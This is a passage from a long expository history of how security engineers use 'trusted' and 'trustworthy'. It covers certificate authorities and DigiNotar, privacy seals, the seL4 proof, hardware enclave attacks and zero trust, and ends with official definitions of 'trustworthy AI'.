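The bank also depends on the chip, on the manufacturer that vouches for the chip's key, and on the first code to run, since no earlier stage took that code's fingerprint. The Trusted Computing Group calls such parts "roots of trust". In *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (2006), Gollmann, a computer scientist in Hamburg, quotes the group's glossary, which defines them as components that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehaviour. This is "trusted" in the security sense. But in the next sentence, the group writes of using these roots to describe the "trustworthiness of the platform".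 Gollmann objects that this destroys the distinction between trusted and trustworthy that engineers had carefully drawn in the 1980s.

The public dispute began in 2002, when Microsoft announced a design code-named Palladium. It would have used a chip of this kind to run selected programs in a protected part of the PC, out of reach of the rest of Windows. The reasoning resembled the case for a security kernel, since Windows was considered too large to secure. David Safford of IBM defended the chip itself, pointing out that it records and signs but cannot stop any program from running, and that the owner can switch it off.

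Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, preferred the name "treacherous computing". He feared that PCs would come to obey software and media companies instead of their owners, for instance by refusing to open a document its author had since withdrawn. Anderson argued in a widely read FAQ that a software company could also use the system to keep out competitors. If a word processor locks its files so that no other program can open them, a customer who switches to a rival has to abandon years of documents.

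Both sides were describing the same mechanism but had different security policies in mind, and the name "trusted computing" did not specify who would do the trusting. Under a film studio's policy, nobody may copy the film, and the PC's owner is one of the attackers. Attestation would let the studio depend on the chip and on Microsoft instead of on the owner's honesty. Under the owner's policy, the owner decides what the machine runs and who reads its files. That policy would now depend on companies whose interests might differ from the owner's. Safford was right about the chip alone, but an owner who can switch it off has little choice if the bank, the studio and the employer all refuse to deal with machines that do not attest. Microsoft never released Palladium in its original form, though Windows later used the chip for disk encryption.

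In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo headed "Trustworthy Computing", in which he told them to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features. Windows developers then spent weeks on training and on reviewing old code. Windows was already trusted in the security sense, so "trustworthy" was the right word for the goal, though buyers would have to judge from later failures and repairs whether Microsoft had met it.

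### Privacy seals and the websites that wanted them

Website seals were meant for a much larger public than chips or card terminals. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, let sites that met its privacy rules show its logo. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, TRUSTe advertised itself as "the #1 privacy brand". In 1999 the agency endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

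Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals behaved any better than others. He checked which of about half a million of the most visited websites appeared on the membership lists of TRUSTe and a smaller scheme, BBBOnLine. He judged the sites' behaviour using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a different e-mail address into each web form and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed every program a site offered on an isolated virtual computer, then scanned that computer for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

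| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A visitor who saw the TRUSTe seal was therefore more than twice as likely to be on a bad site as a visitor to a site without one. Edelman shows with Bayes' rule that a seal should raise a sensible visitor's opinion of a site only if

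P(seal | good site) > P(seal | bad site),

meaning that good sites obtain it more often than bad ones. In his data, 874 of 516,183 good sites had the TRUSTe seal, or 0.17%, against 50 of 13,198 bad sites, or 0.38%. The inequality runs the wrong way.

His explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people the seller least wants, as when sick people are the keenest to buy health insurance. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, and only the sites it accepted paid its fee of up to $7,999 a year. A company with something to hide could therefore get a seal cheaply. BBBOnLine reviewed applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaint record. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

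Edelman suggests that sites can keep paying for a seal that is worse than useless because users learn slowly and may trust it for years based on the reputation of its first members. Old membership lists fit this idea. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. This comparison is weaker than his main result because he had to apply recent ratings to sites as they were up to eight years earlier.

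Sites that seek seals tend to have forms and downloads, which create more opportunities for an automated test to flag a problem. When Edelman compared only sites of this kind, TRUSTe members still did significantly worse, but by a smaller margin. BBBOnLine's apparent advantage is based on three bad sites, is not statistically significant, and disappears in the same comparison.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that one of Edelman's four examples of bad members had never been certified and was on its list because of a database error.

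TRUSTe's complaint about SiteAdvisor is partly fair, because the two were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules required a site to disclose what it did with personal data, but did not limit how much e-mail it sent or what its software did to a visitor's computer. Maxmoolah, a TRUSTe member that offered "free" gifts, reserved the right in its privacy policy to share e-mail addresses, and an address given to it in a test received 485 messages a week. Maxmoolah could do this without breaking its disclosure promises. But visitors seem to have taken the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and TRUSTe sold it to websites partly as a way to build confidence. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual re-checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

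### DigiNotar and the six hundred authorities

A web user can ignore a seal and lose nothing, but the browser depends on certificate authorities automatically. When someone opens a bank's website over an encrypted connection, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor in between. The site sends a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority has signed this file after checking, in theory, that the applicant controls the name. Each browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

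In 2011 the list contained about 600 authorities, and the browser accepted a certificate for any site from any of them. Even if a bank bought its certificate from the most careful authority, a forged one from the most careless would work just as well. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, concludes that "each CA [certificate authority] is a single point of failure". If each of the 600 had a 0.1% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. Banks and their customers could do little about this, since users had no practical way to insist on a safer authority.

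DigiNotar, a Dutch company on the list, began in 1998 as a venture of notaries and operated as what the industry calls a "Trusted Third Party". *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, describes how an intruder took it over. The intruder got into its public web servers on June 17, 2011, and by July 1 had moved through the office network to the protected section with the eight servers that issued certificates. The first forged certificate dates from July 10. The investigators identified 531 forgeries, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates* reported that the forged names included the CIA, MI6 and Mossad.

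DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, inside a room with strong physical protection. Staff had activated some of the keys with smart cards, and the servers were using them to automatically sign routine lists of cancelled certificates. While a key was active, an intruder who controlled a server could have the module sign anything, without stealing the key. As with the IBM 4758, the hardware could be sound and still carry out a compromised program's instructions. The intruder also altered the servers' activity logs, which were stored there too, so the record of the break-in was unreliable.

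The most damaging forged certificate covered every address ending in google.com. For weeks, somebody used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by feeding false entries to the servers that translate site names into network addresses. Victims who thought they were reading their e-mail may have been giving the attacker their passwords. The investigators counted 298,140 network addresses that had received the certificate, 95% of them Iranian. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since several people can share one address and some old browsers left no trace.

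DigiNotar detected the break-in on July 19 and revoked the forged certificates it knew about, but it did not alert browser makers. The public found out after somebody posted the Google certificate online on August 28. An independent auditor had inspected the company every year against a European standard for certificate authorities. According to ENISA, investigators found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection.

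Browser makers could not block the forged certificates individually because nobody had a complete list of them. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced that Firefox would permanently stop accepting DigiNotar's certificates. Mozilla's reasons included the unknown extent of the breach and DigiNotar's six weeks of silence, even though some of the forged certificates were for Mozilla's own browser add-ons site. Google put all DigiNotar certificates on a permanent block list in Chrome.

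Removing DigiNotar from a browser's list of trusted authorities did not block all of its certificates. Other authorities had signed some of them, so a browser could still accept those through the other signature. Mozilla (2011) therefore added an explicit instruction to reject them, and Microsoft issued a similar update. Mozilla had at first agreed to exempt certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, which believed that a separate process had protected them. The government changed its mind after auditing the company, and The Register (2011) reported that Mozilla was dropping the exemption. The final investigation found that the server for government certificates had also been compromised.

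DigiNotar went bankrupt, and Dutch websites had to replace their certificates quickly. Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar because it was small. In March 2011 an attacker had broken into Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market, and ENISA remarks that authorities of that size may be too large to fail. Removing Comodo would have cut users off from a large part of the web, so browsers continued to depend on it even though the break-in had shown that it could fail. ENISA discusses pinning as one remedy. On a visitor's first visit, the site names the authority it uses, and the browser then refuses certificates for that site from any other, so the site's safety in that browser depends on one authority instead of six hundred.

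### Should security engineers stop using the word?

Gollmann had argued five years before DigiNotar that "trust" has too many meanings for a subject that needs precision. For example, programmers say "trusted code" when they mean code with many privileges. This fits the technical sense, but it can make people think somebody has found the code reliable. In the 1990s, "trust management" meant a way of writing access rules as signed credentials, but later researchers took the name literally and set out to manage trust itself. Gollmann would rather have researchers write "access control" or "privileged" when they mean those things.

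He also thinks that the word misrepresents the reasons for decisions. When two companies run a joint project, each gives the other's staff access only to the files the project requires. Describing this as a matter of trust makes the limits seem to imply suspicion, although nobody suspects anyone. He writes that systems with a trusted computing base "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it".

Jerry Leichter argues for keeping a technical sense of "trust" in a 2014 mailing-list post that the blog Financial Cryptography republished. He separates three things that people call trust: what a system's designers assume about a part, what the part actually does, and whether the system's security breaks if the part fails. He says none of these implies another. He finds the third sense especially useful because, like a definition in physics, it depends only on what a part is capable of and leaves out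 belief, motives and certificates. In the DigiNotar case, browser designers assumed that the company would check its applicants. For a time in 2011 it no longer controlled what it signed, and its failure exposed Google's users, including those who had never heard of it.

Leichter accepts that technical uses of ordinary words confuse outsiders, as "work" and "energy" do in physics. Gollmann accepts that a research field may define "trust" as it likes while its members talk among themselves. Their disagreement is more about the audience than the definition, and the evidence from websites and card terminals favours Gollmann. The shoppers, bank customers and web users in these cases were all outsiders, and nobody had told them which sense was meant. Engineers who want to keep the word can say what breaks if the trusted part fails. For example, they can explain "your browser trusts 600 authorities"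 as "any of 600 companies can impersonate your bank".

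## 2008–2026: Proving components correct and reducing what must be trusted

Telling web users that any of 600 companies can impersonate their bank does not reduce the risk. Engineers can reduce it by gathering better evidence about the parts they depend on, or by redesigning the system to depend on fewer of them. Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher in Sydney, argued for both in *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008), a post on his blog microkerneldude. Like Ross Anderson, he separated trusted from trustworthy, and he described official certification as an attempt to ensure that trusted systems are also trustworthy. He thought certification guaranteed nothing, even at the Common Criteria's highest level, which cost $10,000 per line of code by an industry estimate.

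He wanted to shrink the code that security depends on to about 20,000 lines, prove mathematically that that code is secure, and run a large system such as Linux on top without having to trust it. His company sold a kernel for this purpose, and he joked that he might be a bit biased. But in 2009 a team that included him published a proof of this kind for another kernel, seL4.

### The proof of seL4

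A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a kernel that stays small by running device drivers as ordinary programs. According to *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each request does, an executable specification that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code that implements them. The team proved that the executable specification and the C code each refine the description above them, which means that each allows only behavior that the description above it allows.

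Take the queue of programs waiting for a turn on the processor. A specification can treat this as a plain list, while the C code might keep a chain of records scattered through memory, each holding the addresses of its neighbours. The proof needs a relation R that says when a state s of the C program matches a state σ of the specification. Here, they match if following the chain in either direction gives the list. The team had to show that

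if R(σ, s) holds and the C code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the C code updates one neighbour's address and forgets the other, the chain no longer matches the list and the proof fails. Because the condition holds for every possible step, the chain and the list still match after any number of steps. The model lets ordinary programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or mishandles a malformed request.

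A computer checked the proof, which runs to 200,000 lines with its supporting libraries. The team spent about 2.2 person-years on the kernel and 20 on the proof, of which 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page from the same research group, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C. At 220 working days a year, that comes to 7,500 / (11 × 220), or about three lines per person per day, which is within the range of two to six lines estimated in the days of the Orange Book. But by 2009 the tools could handle an ordinary programming language, and a verified kernel no longer had to be slow. In the 1970s, simplifying a kernel at UCLA for a proof had made it ten times slower. seL4 passed a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel with hand-tuned code, although the fast version of seL4's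 code had not yet gone through the proof.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. In slides about the project, Heiser (2009) also reports about 150 bugs in the design and 150 in the specification. The errors in the C code were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification and incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one place the code compared the interrupt controller's "nothing to report" signal with the wrong value.

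Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel and proof would take 8 person-years, about twice the effort of ordinary development. Their paper gives $87 million as the cost of conventional certification for a kernel of this size, but the group's statistics page gives $8.7 million, so the saving is uncertain. Changes can also take a lot of work to re-verify. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

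### What the proof assumes

Heiser had promised in his post to prove properties of both the C and assembly code, but the 2009 proof covered only the C code. The seL4 project lists its current assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | If it is false | What the project does about it |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | The running kernel differs from the proved one | On some processors, a tool now checks the compiled kernel against the C code |
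| The assembly code is correct | The kernel may fail as programs enter or leave it | People review it by hand (about 340 lines on ARM processors) |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in a valid state | The proof does not apply to what happens next | People review about 1,200 lines by hand |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | The kernel may do anything | It warns users to run the hardware within its operating limits |
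| Devices that write directly to memory behave | A faulty device can overwrite the kernel | It tells users to verify the drivers for such devices |
| Timing reveals nothing (secrecy proof only) | One program may infer another's secrets | It states that the proof does not cover timing |

The check on compiled code would also expose a back door like the one Thompson described, if the checking tools are sound. The row about devices shows that a driver running as an ordinary program is still trusted if the device it controls can overwrite the kernel.

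The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the parts that rest on assumptions about hardware and compilers, and defects in configurations that the proof does not cover, such as multiprocessor versions. These are the project's own claims, but they are consistent with the proof working. A company that runs an unverified configuration is in the same position as the banks that ran IBM's unexamined software on a certified card.

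### Proving the wrong thing

Klein and colleagues concede that, as a cynic might say, the proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. But they reply that the specification is easier for people to check, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. The proof also rules out whole classes of error, such as reading memory through an invalid address. And because the code follows the specification, any further property proved of the specification also holds for the code. The project later used this to prove secrecy and protection against unauthorised changes. These theorems hold only if whoever sets up the system does not give separate programs access to each other's data, which recalls McLean's objection to Bell and LaPadula's theorem.

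Reading the specification still takes expertise. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to lecture on it. They also point out that a proof is about a model, not the real machine that has to be secure. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits change in neighbouring cells. The usual model assumes that a cell changes only when a program writes to it, so a successful attack would make the machine insecure even though the theorem was still true.

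In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project denies this in its FAQ. "Proved" can therefore become a label, as "certified" can. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier paper, which says that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions." This seems the right answer to the cynic, because someone who wants to attack or check seL4 can skip 7,500 lines of C and begin with the assumptions in the table above.

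### Testing a proved compiler against ordinary ones

The best independent evidence that proof works comes from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ordinary compilers using Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in output.

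In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. The counts can't be used to rank the compilers, because the researchers spent most of their time on GCC and LLVM and stopped testing the commercial ones after finding a few errors in each.

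CompCert's errors were in parts the proof did not cover. Six came from the unproved stage that first reads the program. Two more arose because CompCert's model of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, though a later tool caught the bad output. The researchers also found a handful of crashes. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the first stage. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no wrong translations in the new version. In the middle stages, where compilers rearrange programs to run faster, they had found 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs but none in CompCert. Csmith did not generate programs that used text strings or fractional numbers, so it could have missed errors in how CompCert handles them. Regehr, one of the researchers, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and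 of the processor are right.

This study also provides evidence about common-cause failure. When three compilers disagreed, the researchers took a vote and suspected the odd one out. Voting works only if compilers rarely make the same mistake, and the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson had found many shared errors among separately written programs. Yang and colleagues suggest that compilers shared fewer errors because most of their bugs are in stages that work on an internal form of the program, which varies a lot between compilers.

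### Hardware enclaves and remote attestation

A kernel proved correct is little help to a customer who rents a server that runs a different one. The customer depends on the cloud provider's operating system and administrators. Hardware enclaves are meant to remove this dependence. The processor encrypts a protected region of memory, and the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter what runs there.

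*What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021), a post by the software company Red Hat, explains that an enclave takes the host machine out of the TCB. The processor remains in it, and Red Hat notes that outsiders cannot currently audit a processor meaningfully. Enclaves vary in how much else they leave in the TCB. Intel's early version, SGX, could protect a single small program, while its later TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Customers can move existing software into a virtual machine more easily, but they have to trust all of that operating system again.

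The customer cannot see the server, so it needs evidence that the protection is on. Remote attestation provides it in much the same way as the TPM's signed reports, except that the processor itself signs the report. The report covers the virtual machine's initial contents and the version of the processor's firmware. The customer checks it against the manufacturer's certificates before sending any secret data.

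AI workloads usually also need a graphics processor, which requires a second report. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a scheme in which the customer checks that this report comes from a genuine Nvidia chip in protected mode and gets reference values for the chip's firmware from Nvidia's service. The customer no longer depends on the cloud provider's software but now depends on signing keys at two manufacturers. Anyone who steals a processor's key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection.

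### Attacks on enclaves, 2018–2026

Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX that researchers published in 2018, exploited the same kind of processor shortcut as Spectre. It let an attacker who could run software on the machine read an enclave's secrets, including the key that Intel's own enclave used to sign attestations. Intel issued updates to the processor's internal code.

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a break-in to old firmware would not affect new firmware. Each firmware version has a number v from 0 to 255, and each chip has a secret root seed. In simplified form, version v receives

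seed(v) = the root seed after 255 − v rounds of a one-way function H.

Firmware version 3 gets a seed made by applying H to the root seed 252 times, and version 4 gets one made by applying it 251 times. Version 4 can compute version 3's seed by applying H once more, but version 3 cannot undo a round to get version 4's. The signing key depends on this seed, so a customer who insists on version 4 is safe even if somebody has broken version 3. The scheme depends on no firmware ever reaching the root seed.

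Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attack needed only software and control of the host machine, and used a flaw that AMD had briefly mentioned in a 2021 bulletin. With the root seed, an attacker can forge attestation reports for every firmware version, including the latest, so customers can no longer protect themselves by insisting on an update. AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack and issued a security notice. Shen and Qin add that AMD publishes nothing about how its chips protect the seed, so customers had to take the most important part of the design on faith.

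TEE.fail, made public in October 2025, works on newer machines but requires physical access. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory in a way that lets an observer recognise repeated data, a weakness Intel accepted to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

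Chuang and colleagues obtained the attestation key of a fully updated Intel server. They could then run AI workloads without any protection and still pass Intel's check. They could also pass Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a graphics processor in a different computer. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine. Intel told them that it cannot fix the encryption in existing chips with an update.

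*Heckler*, an attack cited in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), broke protected virtual machines with malicious interrupts, the signals that tell a processor to stop and handle something else. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weak signature check in February 2025 that let AMD processors accept malicious updates to their internal code.

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. But the cloud provider has physical access to its own servers, and many customers bought enclaves so that they would not have to trust it. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud. An enclave still protects against an outsider who takes over the host's software, provided the firmware has no known hole, and against a provider's employee who cannot get into the server room, but it offers much less protection against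 the provider itself.

One remedy is for customers to check that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or to accept reports only from particular chips known to be in one. A customer who accepts reports from any genuine chip can be deceived with one stolen key, like a browser that accepts certificates from any of 600 authorities. Accepting only listed chips is similar to pinning, and makes the customer depend on whoever keeps the list.

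### Zero trust and the service that decides

Networks had a similar problem. Companies put a firewall between their computers and the internet and treated the machines inside as safe. In *What Must We Trust?* (2015), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University recalls that office computers relied for critical files on a shared file server that nobody counted as part of the trusted computing base (TCB). Neumann's *Principled Assuredly Trustworthy Composable Architectures* (2004) paraphrases computer scientist Leslie Lamport's definition of a distributed system as one in which "you have to trust components whose mere existence may be unknown to you."

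*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST (SP 800-207), sets out the alternative. Being on the company's network gives a user no access to anything. When somebody requests a file or a service, an enforcement point holds the request while a program called the policy engine decides whether to allow it, based on the user's identity, the condition of their device, and the rules for that resource. The user's identity comes from an identity provider, the service that manages accounts and logins.

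Suppose the payroll company lets all forty laptops in its office reach the salary list, and an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each laptop in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder can read the list that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. Under zero trust, only the clerk's and the two directors' laptops can reach the list, but the company also depends on the policy engine and the identity provider. If each of those services also has a 1% chance of failing that year, the chance that an intruder can read the list is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Zero trust would reduce the risk to the list as long as each service's chance of failing in a year was below about 17%.

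The company has gained a lot, but "zero trust" describes the result poorly. The policy engine is a reference monitor for a network, and the company trusts it as much as the military trusted its kernels. It is also harder to analyse than the small monitor James Anderson's panel wanted, because it draws on device records, activity logs and reports of new threats. If an attacker can alter the device records, an infected laptop may look healthy. NIST's guide lists interference with the decision process and stolen logins among the threats to such a system.

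Reducing trust therefore moves it to other parts, which is worthwhile if the new list of trusted parts is shorter and the evidence about them is better. seL4 does best by this standard because its list is short and anyone can inspect it. Enclaves shorten the list, but customers have little evidence about the processor at the top of it. Zero trust shortens the list for each resource, but every list includes the identity provider. An intruder who controls that provider can log in as the payroll clerk, either director, or anyone at any other company that uses it.

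## 2018–2026: Policy documents adopt "trustworthy AI" and "trusted AI"

The seL4 correctness proof shows that the code meets a specification. When governments began asking for "trustworthy" artificial intelligence (AI), they had no equivalent specification, because nobody knows how to write down everything that a chatbot or a road-sign recognition program should do. Officials and their advisers listed good properties instead. These lists cover far more than "won't fail", and some of the surrounding text concerns public confidence in AI, which is separate from whether AI has those properties.

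### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

The word "trustworthy" reached AI partly through computer security. The US National Science Foundation called its funding programme for security research Trusted Computing in 2001, Cyber Trust in 2004 and Trustworthy Computing in 2007. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recounts this history in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) and argues that AI should be the next step. She starts from "trustworthy computing" as both a research field and the subject of Bill Gates's 2002 memo.

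According to Wing, two decades of research had given "trustworthy" six overlapping meanings: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. AI needs additional properties because it fails in unfamiliar ways. Graffiti on a stop sign, for example, can make a program misclassify the sign. Wing adds accuracy on new data, robustness to small changes in the input, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical conduct, and leaves the list open for "others, yet to be identified".

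Some of these describe people's responsibilities and conduct rather than properties of a component. Accountability concerns who answers for the outcome, and ethical conduct partly concerns how people collected the data, so an engineer could not determine either by examining every number inside a model.

Wing also asks whether mathematical proof could work for AI. The conventional claim is

E, M ⊨ P,

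which means that a program M has property P as long as its environment behaves as E describes. For seL4, the correct compiler and the well-behaved hardware belong to E. For a model that has learned from examples, she proposes

D, M ⊨ P,

where D describes the data, including data the model has not yet met. If D covers only daylight photographs of road signs, the proof guarantees nothing at night. Proving P for every possible D would be pointless, since nobody expects a model of road signs to handle random noise. So somebody has to describe the data that the world will supply, and Wing points out that this may take the same assumptions that went into building the model. With seL4, the remaining doubt falls on a short list of assumptions that a reader can check. Here much of it falls on D, which may be about as hard to get right as the model. Wing adds that nobody has yet formalised some of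 the properties, such as transparency, and that it may be impossible.

### The official lists

The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write its guidelines. The Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out in December and drew more than 500 comments. According to the final version, the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published in April, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and meet seven requirements. After a trial with volunteers, the group turned the requirements into a checklist in July 2020. Developers fill it in themselves, much as websites had described their own conduct to TRUSTe.

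In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2020 to promote "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies. President Biden's October 2023 order had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The standards agency NIST gave the most detailed American definition. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

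| Concern | Wing | European Commission | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | Reliability, accuracy, availability | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| It does no harm and resists attack | Safety, security, robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Safe; secure and resilient |
| It protects personal data | Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| People can find out how it works | Transparency, interpretability | Transparency | Transparent; explainable and interpretable |
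| It treats people fairly | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Somebody answers for it | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable |
| People stay in charge | No separate entry | Human agency and oversight | No separate entry |
| It is good for society and the environment | Partly, under ethics | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry |

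The three lists agree on most of the middle rows and differ in the top and bottom rows. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Never trust, always verify*, collected a larger set of 100 reports on trustworthy AI that governments, companies and other bodies had published since 2017. The 33 keywords they extracted include "solidarity", "democracy" and "trustworthy" itself. They concluded that policymakers seem to have different ideas of what makes AI trustworthy.

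A list can also change with the government. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a note now at the top of the framework. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that the plan also calls for the government's AI suppliers to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". In August 2026 NIST was still revising the framework. Such changes alter what counts as trustworthy, but not the systems or anyone's dependence on them.

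Companies adopted the vocabulary too. IBM named a family of free tools for checking models for bias and vulnerability to attack "Trusted AI", auditing firms sold advice on "trustworthy AI", and a Trusted Tech Alliance existed by 2026. For IBM, "trusted" meant that a model had good properties, or at least that somebody had tested it for them. In Anderson's sense, by contrast, a trusted AI is one that can break the security policy.

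### Attitude, properties and dependence

Official writing on AI uses the vocabulary of trust for three things, and each of them can be present without the others.

In one sense, trust is an attitude that people have. In a 2020 White Paper, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Here the problem is people's unwillingness to use AI, which an effective advertising campaign could overcome without improving any system.

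"Trustworthy" can also mean having a set of good properties. A system must satisfy the Commission's seven requirements "in order to be deemed trustworthy", whether or not people like it.

Official texts seldom use "trusted" to mean "depended on", but they do discuss dependence. In its guidance on measurement, NIST tells organisations to bear in mind that "certain types of failures can cause greater harm". How much harm a failure causes depends on what people use the system for. Suppose the payroll company uses a language model to write birthday greetings, and later has the same model write the payment file for the bank. The staff like the model equally well in both jobs, and it would score the same on most of the rows in the table, but only in the second job could its mistakes leave somebody unpaid.

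The White Paper moves from the properties of AI systems to people's attitudes towards them. Its rules for AI systems are supposed to create an "ecosystem of trust", which "should give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications". The rules might well improve the systems, but citizens may not notice. NIST makes a similar jump when it writes that by promoting understanding, "transparency increases confidence in the AI system." If a company disclosed that its medical program misses one tumour in five, confidence ought to fall, and the disclosure would have served its purpose. Tidjon and Khomh go furthest, writing that an AI system's current trustworthiness is a function of "how it is perceived by the user", which would make a fraudulent product trustworthy until its victims discovered the fraud.

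Elsewhere, NIST distinguishes the two meanings. It warns that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is. Here transparency is a source of evidence, as a published design is for an encryption program. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for guidance on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". In that title, "critical" means that people depend on the infrastructure, and "trustworthy" is what the AI is required to be, which is how a safety engineer would use the words.

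Treating trustworthiness as a list raises the question of how the entries combine. NIST writes that it is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Imagine that somebody scored a system from 0 to 1 and gave it 0.9 on six characteristics and 0.4 on privacy. The average is

(6 × 0.9 + 0.4) / 7 = 0.83,

but by the weakest-characteristic rule the system gets 0.4. Giving up some accuracy to make it easier to interpret would then achieve nothing until somebody fixed the privacy problem. Yet NIST also tells organisations to balance the characteristics against each other, and says that not all of them apply in every setting. It leaves the thresholds to human judgment, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

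In security engineering, the weakest link is a part of the system, whereas for NIST it is a property of the whole system. A product might do well on all seven of NIST's characteristics in a laboratory and then depend, in use, on a data supplier that nobody has examined. The European experts asked that "all actors and processes" in the system's context be trustworthy throughout its life. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes and criticises this passage. If all those actors and processes were treated as a trusted computing base, it would be too large for anyone to build an assurance argument for it.

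### Can anyone trust a machine?

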